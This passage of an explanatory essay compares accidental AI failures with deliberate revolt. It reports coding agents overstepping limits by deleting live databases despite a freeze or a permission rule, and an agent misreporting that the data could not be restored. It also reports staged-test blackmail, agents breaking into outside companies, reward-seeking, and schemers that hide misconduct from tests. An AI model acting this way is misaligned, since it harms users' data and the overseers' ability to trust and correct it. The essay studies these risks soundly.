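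Automation may have contributed more to the Erith fire, since moving robots ran into each other. Ocado's statement doesn't explain the collision, which could have been caused by an error in the software that directs traffic, a lost signal or a broken wheel. *Incident 126* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, nevertheless describes Ocado as having allegedly developed and deployed an AI system that harmed Ocado.

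The fire that began with an electrical fault destroyed a warehouse, while the one that began with a robot collision closed part of a warehouse for a few days. The outcomes depended much more on how soon people and sprinklers responded than on what started the fires.

### The robot that reportedly took a man for a box

On 7 November 2023, an industrial robot crushed a man to death at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a robotics company and had come to check the robot's sensor. The robot was used to lift boxes of peppers onto pallets.

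The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) cites a Yonhap news agency report that the robot had apparently failed to tell the man from the boxes. This account seems to have come from the police, who believed that the sensor had recognised him as a box, according to Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. If they were right, this was an ordinary error of perception, much like the dusty sensor in the warehouse example.

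A day later, the police gave a different account. An investigator said the machine simply picked up boxes and put them on pallets, and was not an advanced, AI-powered robot. Another official said security footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the machine. "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box," the official said, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023).

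On that account, the sensor correctly detected a box and the robot operated as designed, so better box recognition would not have saved the man. The failure lay in whatever allowed the arm to move at full force while someone was within its reach. The police were still examining whether the machine was defective and whether human error had played a part.

The first version of the story also appears in the AI Incident Database, which lists the death as Incident 599. The database's title for the incident mentions only a stacking robot fatally crushing an employee, but one of the attached reports is The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot that mistook him for a box* (2023). Anyone who uses the database to count people killed by AI will therefore include this man, although the police said no AI was involved in his death.

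Deaths of this kind are more common than the coverage implied. Asia Business Daily cites South Korean statistics that record 355 casualties from industrial robots between 2011 and 2020, including 29 deaths. In just over half of the cases, the machine had caught or pinched someone. The newspaper also reports that in Jangseong that June, a colleague accidentally started a machine while a woman was cleaning it, and its robotic arm killed her.

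This is almost the same accident as in the warehouse example, except that a person gave the command. A company deciding whether to let an AI system restart its conveyors needs to know how often the system would restart one with somebody inside, and how often its own staff do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a bad sensor reading. MCAS followed fixed rules and involved no AI, but the crashes are still the best-documented case of an automated system causing mass deaths by acting on a false input.

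The software, MCAS, was designed to lower the nose when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. It took that angle from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. On the Lion Air flight, the two sensors differed by about 21 degrees before takeoff. Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that a repair workshop had most likely miscalibrated the replacement sensor on the left side. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS responded to the false reading.

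The MCAS software pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots could move the stabiliser back with a switch, but releasing the switch reset the software. If the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. According to a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, no matter how far it had already moved. Repeated commands could add up until the crew could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

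The Lion Air captain kept the aircraft level for a time by countering each command. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much correction the aircraft needed. The next activation lasted eight seconds and moved the stabiliser setting from 5.4 units to 3.4. The first officer raised it only to 3.6, and further activations lowered it again. By the end, the force on the control column had reached 103 pounds and the aircraft was still descending.

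The captain overrode MCAS many times, and each time the software waited a few seconds and did the same thing again. It was applying a rule to a wrong number, and it had no goal and no model of the pilots. Yet someone who saw only the flight data could easily conclude that the aircraft was fighting its crew, and an AI agent that behaved this way in a laboratory would probably make headlines for defying its operators. Persistence against an operator's commands is therefore weak evidence of revolt unless investigators can also establish what the system knew.

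Several safeguards failed. Boeing meant every 737 MAX to have an alert that told pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose airlines had chosen an optional display, and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error after the aircraft entered service, decided it was not a safety issue, and planned to fix it in the next display update. The flight manuals didn't mention MCAS.

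The crew was the remaining safeguard. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction in time. KNKT found that this assumption was consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. During the flight, the control column was shaking to warn of a stall, the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes, and air traffic control issued eight heading changes. The first officer found the right checklist about four minutes after the captain first asked for an emergency procedure.

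The aircraft had also had the same fault on its previous flight, when a different crew coped with it and landed in Jakarta. But they left the shaking column and the emergency procedure they had used out of the aircraft's log, so neither the maintenance staff nor the next crew knew about them. KNKT lists nine contributing factors, and by its definition, removing any one of them would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Perrow's theory of normal accidents would predict such a list.

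Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself. This gave the pilots more to do but didn't change the software. Four months later, a second 737 MAX crashed, and the FAA grounded the model. Boeing then changed the software to compare both sensors and do nothing if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. The software now activates only once each time the angle rises too high, and it can't push the nose down further than a pilot can correct. The FAA also required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew reacts.

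Investigators still disagree about why the sensor failed on the Ethiopian flight. Ethiopia's investigators blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB (2023), thinks an object, most likely a bird, knocked off part of the sensor, and that Ethiopia's report paid too little attention to the performance of the people involved. But both agencies agree on the role of MCAS. A controller that relies on one sensor can cause the same crash whether the sensor fails because of a workshop error, a wiring fault or a bird strike.

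Boeing can still be at fault even if its machine failed through ordinary error. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In November 2025, a judge dismissed a criminal conspiracy charge against Boeing at the government's request. Under its deal with the government, the company agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, Fortune (2025) reports.

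### Coding agents that deleted databases

In the software cases, an AI system made the harmful decision itself. Coding agents write and run programs for a user, and some have permission to change a company's live systems.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from making further changes. By Lemkin's public account, the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data could not be restored, which turned out to be false. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones so that an agent experimenting during development could not damage live data.

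PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, suffered a similar loss in April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it found that some login credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that a single command deleted the live database and all the backups on the volume in nine seconds.

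TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that Railway's system did not require confirmation before deleting the data and stored the backups on the same volume. The agent had also found an access token, a kind of digital key, with much broader permissions than PocketOS had realised. Rental companies could not access their customers' bookings during the 30-hour outage. PocketOS recovered the data two days later.

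If an agent ignored an instruction, rather than misunderstanding what it was allowed to do, the incident would be a knowing violation. The PocketOS incident looks like one at first. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. It said it should have asked first and wrote, "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch".

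This confession is weaker evidence than it seems. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot's own report. A model asked to explain a disaster can compare the rules with the result and write a plausible admission, whether or not it considered the rules beforehand. Anthropic had the opposite problem with the Claude agents that broke into outside companies, because it relied too heavily on written reasoning that made them look innocent.

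What the agent thought it was deleting also matters. TechSpot describes the deletion as an error that should have stayed in "staging", a test copy of the system. If the agent believed it was deleting something from the test copy, it broke the rule about asking permission and also misjudged what the command would do. Most of the damage at PocketOS would then have come from the misjudgment, an ordinary error.

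A replay like those AISI ran on Mythos 5, with the volume clearly labelled as live customer data, would help to separate the two.

The Replit case is a somewhat clearer example of an ignored instruction, because Lemkin had explicitly forbidden any changes. But the agent may have lost track of the freeze during a long session, and its false statement about restoring the data could have been a lie or a bad guess. Neither agent appears to have been rebelling, since deleting a customer's database didn't give it more freedom or make it harder to switch off.

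Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. That seems fair, since a tired employee with the same token could also have deleted everything in one command. But a tired employee would be less likely to find the token and use it within seconds without telling anyone. Similar losses continued through the year. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

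### The strike on a school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American forces were using Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

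Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The system was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

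None of these explanations involves a system that intended to hit a school. If the records still showed the building's former use and nothing in the system's data contradicted them, the failure was like the dusty sensor case. If the system had newer images and misinterpreted them, it was more like the misread gate case. If officers received warnings and ignored them, the failure was human and might have happened with paper maps. Without the official findings, nobody outside the investigation can tell which of these contributed most.

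A pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours makes final human approval a weaker safeguard than it sounds, particularly if the person giving it has no independent source to check the recommendation against. That pace is one target every 86 seconds, so ten officers working around the clock could give each target about 14 minutes if they did nothing else. Planners may have checked many of the targets long before the war, so the pace alone doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

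### What incident counts can show

Neither individual cases nor a count of them can show how common each kind of failure is without the total number of jobs. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security and would benefit if companies worried more about such damage, but the cases may well be real. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how many jobs agents completed without trouble. The 188 cases would mean damage in about one job in 5,300 if agents did a million jobs, but only one in 5.3 million if they did a billion.

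Surveys have a different problem, which is that the word "rogue" is ambiguous. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the agents had affected these firms' businesses or customers, but "rogue" does not necessarily mean that the agents rebelled. Journalists use the word for almost any malfunction. Tom's Hardware used it for an accident in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, and had also written that the PocketOS agent "goes rogue". If the managers in the survey understood the word in the same way, their answers measure how often agents go wrong, but not why.

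Incident databases are also inconsistent. The AI Incident Database includes a collision between grocery robots, the cause of which Ocado has not explained, and a death that the police attributed to a simple machine. These entries inflate the number of AI accidents. Other accidents never reach a database, because a company can usually restore its files and say nothing. The PocketOS accident became famous because the company's founder wrote about it publicly and shared an unusually quotable confession.

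None of the accidents described here was a revolt. The break-in at Hugging Face was far more deliberate than any of them, but even that was a knowing violation in pursuit of a test score. The lack of a clear case of rebellion is informative because people have been looking hard for one, and it would attract enormous attention. Operators of today's systems are much more likely to face a mistake or a broken rule than a rebellion.

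But revolts would be harder to notice than errors, which weakens the evidence from their apparent absence. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, whereas a system that had secretly copied itself or altered its logs would be trying to avoid detection. A developer that caught such a system in its own laboratory might not publish the finding.

Even a perfect sample would leave some doubt. If investigators examined 188 incidents, chosen at random from all that had occurred, and found no revolt, they could be 95% confident that revolts made up less than about 1.6% of incidents. If the true share were higher, a sample of that size would include at least one revolt more than 95% of the time. The finding would be reassuring about the systems in the sample but much less so about more capable ones, and it would not show how much damage a single revolt could do.

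## Whether AI errors are consistent or random

Incident reports show how past systems failed. To learn how the next ones will fail, a company can give a model the same job many times. A revolt that takes many steps requires a system to keep pursuing the same wrong goal, and it is hard to see what that goal could be if the model fails differently on every attempt. When the model fails the same way every time, something in the model or its instructions is reliably causing the error.

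*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure whether AI errors are consistent or random. The researchers, working in a fellowship run by Anthropic, found that models' errors become less consistent as tasks get longer. They concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements are good evidence about how consistent errors are, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI would rebel.

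### Dividing an error into bias and variance

Suppose the warehouse system has to state the load limit of a shelf, and the correct answer is 1,000 kg. An engineer asks it many times. The distance between its average answer and the correct one is its bias. Its variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their own average. If "error" means the average squared distance from the correct answer, then

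error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

The share of an AI's error that comes from random variation ranges from 0, when every attempt is wrong in the same way, to 1, when the answers vary but are right on average.

| The system's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
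| Always 1,100 kg | 1,100 kg | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 900 kg or 1,100 kg, equally often | 1,000 kg | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 kg three times in four, 1,400 kg once | 1,100 kg | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 0.75 |

A system that always answers 1,100 kg and one that alternates between 900 and 1,100 kg have the same error, but their error-incoherence scores are at opposite ends of the scale. The system that sometimes answers 1,400 kg is right most of the time, but it has the largest error because squaring gives a 400 kg miss a lot of weight. It makes the same mistake every time it is wrong, yet its score of 0.75 still counts as mostly inconsistent because it doesn't make that mistake on every attempt.

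Most of the tasks in the study don't have a number as their answer. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues had the leading models assign a probability to each option. They used a version of the formula based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For coding tasks, they scored each automatic test 1 if the model's program passed and 0 if it failed, then compared the results with a row of ones. To score a whole set of questions, they divided the total variance by the total error, so questions a model does badly on count for more.

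In the coding version, if a program fails a particular test in a share q of attempts, the error is q, the squared bias is q², and the variance is q(1 − q), so error-incoherence is 1 − q. A test that fails in three attempts out of 30 scores 0.9, and one that fails every time scores 0. A model that fails 10% of tests overall could therefore score anywhere from 0, if it always fails the same tests, to 0.9, if each test fails in one attempt out of ten.

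### Longer work, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tests included difficult science questions from GPQA, 5,700 general knowledge questions from MMLU, and 500 real software problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench. They also included safety questions, such as how a model feels about being switched off.

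They generally gathered at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten different sets of worked examples in front of each question and collected three answers with each set. The measured variance therefore includes a model's sensitivity to irrelevant changes in its instructions as well as the randomness in how it generates text.

In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Question difficulty could explain this, since models think longer about hard questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the *same* question, split at the model's median reasoning length. The longer attempts were much less consistent but about as accurate. The same was true of coding attempts with more actions.

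This comparison shows that question difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistent errors. A model that has lost track of the problem may both reason for longer and give a more arbitrary answer. Another result makes this more plausible. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself caused inconsistent errors, a larger budget should have increased error-incoherence.

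One of the safety questions, about being disconnected, bears directly on revolt. Sonnet 4 switched between two opposing answers to it on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable in the set, so it isn't typical. Still, a model with a firm wish to stay on, and no reason to hide it, would not answer so inconsistently. These answers don't show what the model would do about an actual shutdown.

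Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025, and the models they tested are now several generations old. The coding attempts also had a limit of one hour and 250 messages, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later kept their message board going for days. The trend might continue in runs that long, or it might flatten if newer agents are better at noticing that they have gone wrong.

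### Larger models and repeated attempts

The effect of model size is much less clear. Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes on each group. Larger models made fewer errors on every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models or slightly more so, but that trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern on MMLU, while the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent with size on the hardest group. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length was a better predictor than model size of how inconsistent the errors were.

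A more artificial experiment gave a clearer result. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They started each network from 4,096 different points and let it take 2,048 steps on its own. Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues think this means that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

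If that holds for large language models, revolt is less of a worry, because a system would tend to learn what its operators want before it became good at long plans. But these networks had only one objective to learn, and every training example demonstrated it correctly. They also always took the step they rated most probable, so the variance came from different starting points rather than repeated attempts at the same problem. That makes the result hard to compare with the others.

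Combining several attempts makes errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group, and the bias stayed the same.

In the shelf example, averaging four answers from the system that alternates between 900 and 1,100 kg reduces its error from 10,000 to 2,500, but averaging doesn't help the system that always answers 1,100 kg. The system that is right three times in four gives an average of 1,100 kg, so the more answers the engineer averages, the more reliably the result is 100 kg too high. Taking its most common answer would work much better. Neither method can be used for an action that can't be undone, such as restarting a belt with someone inside.

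### The survey behind the "hot mess" theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who co-wrote the study, first proposed that more intelligent systems behave less consistently in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He argued that pursuing a single well-defined goal is a very strong constraint on behaviour, and that it should get harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. People, for example, are the most intelligent animals, but they often abandon New Year's resolutions within weeks.

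Sohl-Dickstein tested this with a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence. The remaining six ranked them by coherence, which the survey explained as how well an entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of one fixed set of goals and how far it avoids undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the participants the hypothesis. In every category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

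Those precautions are sensible, but the survey measured the impressions of 11 people. A person may say that a worm pursues a single goal mainly because they know so little about worms, while they can list a famous scientist's contradictions much more easily.

Even if the rankings are right, less coherent things aren't necessarily safer. One reader replying to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of the later study posted on the forum LessWrong, agreed that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees. Google is also far more powerful now. The same reader argued that a worm may be more coherent than a human, but an orca would be much safer living next to the worm.

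### The critique on LessWrong and the authors' reply

The critic objects mainly to the word "incoherence", the measure's original name. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself, but in the study the word describes only how a model's errors divide between bias and variance. A model could make almost no errors and still be highly "incoherent" if those few were random. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as coherent. The critic argues that the study measures the technical property and then draws conclusions about the ordinary one.

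The critic also thought the abstract was slanted about model size. It emphasised the settings in which larger models were less consistent, although in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved. For example, Gemma 3's errors on MMLU became more consistent with size in four of the five groups of questions. The critic toned down this complaint after a reader pointed out that some results were mixed.

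The critic objected that the smaller networks that imitated an algorithm missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they had a competing goal. A drop in that kind of bias is therefore little evidence that a more capable system would be free of wrong goals.

One of the study's authors replied that some of this criticism was fair. The author said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for the measure, because calling it "coherence" had conflated it with how few errors a model makes and with whether the errors within a single attempt resemble each other. The author also accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligent systems.

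The revisions are modest. *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses the term "error-incoherence", although its abstract in the 2026 ICLR conference listing still has the old term. In the accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues changed "Our results are evidence" to "Our results are a piece of evidence". They also replaced a heading about the findings shifting alignment priorities with a milder one about worrying relatively more about reward hacking, and added a point about the limits of their method. An author apologised for the original post, which they had put together much more hastily than the paper.

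The authors stood by their main inference that errors will become less consistent overall, since more capable models will get longer tasks. They maintained that larger models do not *reliably* make more consistent errors, and that the effect of length is very robust. They also argued that a model whose errors are almost all variance would be safer, because copies that strayed from the intended goal would stray in different directions, and any one copy would have trouble sticking to a bad plan.

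The two sides also disagreed about how easily a goal-directed system could arise. Hägele and colleagues point out that language models are not naturally optimisers, or systems that steer towards one outcome. They argue that only a tiny fraction of the ways such a complex system could behave amount to optimising a fixed goal. The critic replied, with an argument written by Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of producing grammatical English, which language models do very well because developers train them to. Hägele and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that developers have to work for every property they want. But developers are working hard to build agents that can pursue a goal for days, so this point gives little reason to expect those developers to fail.

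A reader of the critique offered a better argument for connecting variance with safety. A system that is very good at planning but has the wrong goal can usually tell which action serves that goal best, so it should choose that action nearly every time and fail consistently. A highly capable model with scattered failures is probably not such a system. The same reader thought the study was only extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI would be confused rather than scheming, which seems about right. Another reader noted an exception in games such as poker, where the best strategy includes choosing at random, so a skilled opponent can look inconsistent on purpose.

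### Consistency is a poor guide to intent

A system can make consistent errors without having a hidden goal. A badly calibrated scale that reads 100 kg too high today will do the same tomorrow. The dusty sensor in the warehouse would miss the technician on every attempt until the dust was removed, so the system's error-incoherence would be 0. The software on the Boeing 737 MAX also responded to the same false reading in the same way until the aircraft crashed. An investigator can infer from bias that the cause is stable, but the cause could be dirt, a bad rule, missing information or a hidden goal.

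High variance doesn't rule out misconduct either. The formula for pass/fail tests also applies to a system that either misbehaves or doesn't. If it misbehaves in a share q of attempts, its error-incoherence is 1 − q. Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs of Anthropic's staged test, would score 0.04. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the UK AI Security Institute's exercise in nine of 43 runs, so it would score 0.79, and most of its misconduct would count as random variation.

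That description fits the worst of those nine runs very poorly. Mythos 5's behaviour varied a lot between runs, but in that one it persisted in its campaign against the software maintainer. To the person targeted, consistency within a run matters far more than consistency between runs. The reply to the critique lists consistency within a run as a separate property, and the paper's measure doesn't capture it.

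A system that rebelled only when it expected to succeed could produce the same pattern. Suppose the warehouse system always restarts the belt to prevent a shutdown when it puts its chance of success above 40%, but does so in only one run out of 20. It would score 0.95, although it applied the same rule and had the same goal in every run.

The authors replied that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. This is true of a schemer that acts during the test. But one that behaves perfectly until the test is over makes no errors during it, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

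The size of each part of the error can also be misleading. Suppose an AI system weighs 10,000 parcels for a cargo aircraft. It records each parcel as half a kilogram too light, plus a random error of 2 kg in either direction. The squared bias is 0.25 and the variance is 4, so error-incoherence is 0.94. Across the whole load, the random errors mostly cancel out and typically come to about 200 kg, while the bias adds up to 5,000 kg of unrecorded weight. The bias therefore causes almost all the danger, even though it accounts for only 6% of the measured error.

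A slight tendency shared by many copies of one AI model would resemble the half-kilogram bias. Each copy might favour its own continued operation a little too much, and the effect could be too small to notice in any one of them. Bias isn't always worse than random error, though. When a single act does the damage, as with a belt or a missile, there are no other errors to cancel out a random one.

The idea that scattered errors prevent a coordinated revolt also assumes that the copies act independently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through their message board, and some in the AI Security Institute's exercise used instructions left by an earlier agent. In both cases, something one agent happened to do influenced what others did. Thirty separate attempts at a question can't reveal this influence, because the attempts have no contact with each other.

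### Tests with known answers can't find hidden goals

To calculate bias, a researcher has to know the right answer. Hägele and colleagues chose science questions and programs with automatic tests because the right answer is easy to determine for these tasks. It is much harder for an open-ended job such as running a warehouse for a month, where many decisions would be acceptable. For safety questions with open answers, they could measure only how much the answers varied in meaning, not how far they were from the correct one. A hidden goal is harder still, because nobody knows what to compare the system's behaviour with.

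Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into two parts. The first is the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded. The second, goal misspecification, is the gap between what its training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe their tasks had no meaningful misspecification, since the right answer was also the one rewarded. As models improve, variance and the first gap should both shrink. Misspecification would remain, and they worry that it would come to account for most of the error.

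In version (c) of the warehouse accident, the system restarts the belt because its objective counts parcels and omits people. A more capable system would pursue that objective more reliably, so better training would make its harmful behaviour more consistent. The study's prediction of scattered, accident-like failures therefore applies mainly where the developers have rewarded the right thing.

### Why training may favour consistent reward-seeking

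A model could also learn to pursue the reward itself. Tests with accurate scoring, such as science questions, can't reveal this. Where the scoring has errors, a reward-seeking model would tend to exploit them whenever it could, so its failures would be consistent.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a reason to expect this from reinforcement learning. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes mathematically which pressures make a trait more or less common during training. The method predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

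The variety in training that makes an agent more generally capable would also strengthen a habit of working out what the scorer rewards. Suppose developers have enough computing power for 10,000 training attempts. If they use them all on sorting parcels, a trick that works only for sorting could earn a reward 10,000 times. If they spread the attempts evenly over 100 different jobs, the same trick could earn a reward only 100 times, but the habit of working out what the scorer rewards could still be useful in all 10,000.

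*Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion from a simpler mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be. This is a toy model, and researchers would have to measure how rare reward-seeking reasoning is in a real system before training.

But an honest wish to do what the operators want is also useful across 100 jobs. It earns as much reward as reward-seeking where the scoring is accurate, and less only where the scoring rewards cheating. So varied training alone doesn't determine which of the two a model will learn. That depends partly on how often the scorers reward cheating, and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack describes training that did reward it.

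Experiments on real models have produced conflicting results. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided with their grader more often than earlier ones. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports trying the same method on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a training-course project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seeking. Because Olmo 3 is an open model, other researchers can look for the reason.

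## Which failure deserves priority

The warehouse company could spend its one safety budget on second sensors and staff training, which would mostly prevent ordinary errors, or on checking whether its AI system is working against it. AI developers and governments face the same choice on a larger scale. People who disagree about it often accept the same evidence but judge the two failures by different criteria.

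### Four tests of priority

Ordinary error comes first if failures are ranked by how often they happen. AI agents have already destroyed a good deal of data by mistake, while nobody has documented a clear revolt outside a staged test. Knowing violations, such as the attack on Hugging Face, rank somewhere in between.

Priority also depends on how bad each failure could be. An accident could kill thousands of people, and many more if it led to a nuclear war. A revolt could be even worse, because a system trying to keep control would also work against the people repairing the damage.

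It also matters whether people can learn from a failure and try again. Boeing fixed the 737 MAX after two crashes, but a permanent AI takeover would leave nobody able to apply what they had learned. Most revolts would be far less severe. A company that caught its system copying itself to another server could shut it down, find out how the copying happened and warn others. So recoverability mainly distinguishes a permanent takeover from other failures, including smaller revolts.

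The remaining test is tractability, or how much harm an extra unit of effort would prevent. Working on an enormous problem can still be a poor use of another engineer's time if nobody knows how to reduce the danger.

### A break-even example

Invented numbers show how frequency and severity combine. Suppose accidents cost a company 100 units a year and a revolt would cost it 1,000,000. The expected losses match when

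yearly chance of revolt × 1,000,000 = 100

which gives a chance of 1 in 10,000. If the chance is really 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from revolt is ten times the loss from accidents. If it is 1 in 1,000,000, accidents cost a hundred times as much as revolt.

Nobody can directly measure a yearly chance of revolt as small as 1 in 10,000. A company would need about 30,000 years without a revolt to be 95% confident that the chance was below that. Ten thousand similar companies could together build up that record in three years, but only if they ran the same systems throughout and would have noticed a revolt. Developers replace their models far more often than every three years.

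The example also assumes that accidents cause the same loss every year. Suppose instead that the company learns enough from each year's accidents to cut the next year's loss by 10%. Its total loss from accidents would then never exceed 1,000 units, however long it stayed in business. A constant annual 1 in 10,000 chance of revolt would add up to an expected loss of almost 10,000 units over a century. The two dangers are equal in the first year, but over the century the expected loss from revolt is about ten times as large.

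Companies don't always learn from ordinary errors, though. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database nine months after Replit's agent had publicly done much the same thing. Companies can also learn about revolt from staged tests and failed attempts, which would make it less likely over time.

### How tractability can reverse the ranking

Now suppose the yearly chance of revolt is 1 in 1,000, so its expected loss is 1,000 units a year, against 100 for accidents. The company can hire one more engineer. An engineer working on accidents would add sensors and interlocks that halve the expected loss from them, preventing 50 units of loss a year. Looking for hidden goals instead would reduce the expected loss by only 10 units, because the methods are still poor and would cut the chance of revolt by only 1%. The company should work on accidents first, even though revolt is the bigger danger.

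Accidents should not keep priority indefinitely, because each additional engineer prevents less loss. A second engineer on accidents would halve the remaining loss, preventing 25 units, a third would prevent 12.5, and a fourth only 6.25. The fourth engineer should therefore work on revolt.

The ranking can also reverse the other way. Suppose the chance of revolt is only 1 in 100,000, for an expected loss of 10 units a year, and the company's accident programme is already so good that another engineer would reduce accidents by just 2%. Suppose also that the AI system has a password that lets it disable its own off switch. If removing the password halves the chance of revolt, that saves 5 units a year, compared with 2 for adding the engineer.

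These answers depend heavily on guesses about what the work would achieve. In the first case, if the engineer could cut the chance of revolt by 6% instead of 1%, the saving would be 60 units, and preventing revolt would take priority from the start. Much of the disagreement about priority is about how far the work could reduce the chance of revolt, although people more often argue about how likely a revolt is.

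### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Expert estimates could replace some of the invented numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, but experts rated the severity of only those they knew about.

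For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts gave one set of estimates assuming business as usual and another assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

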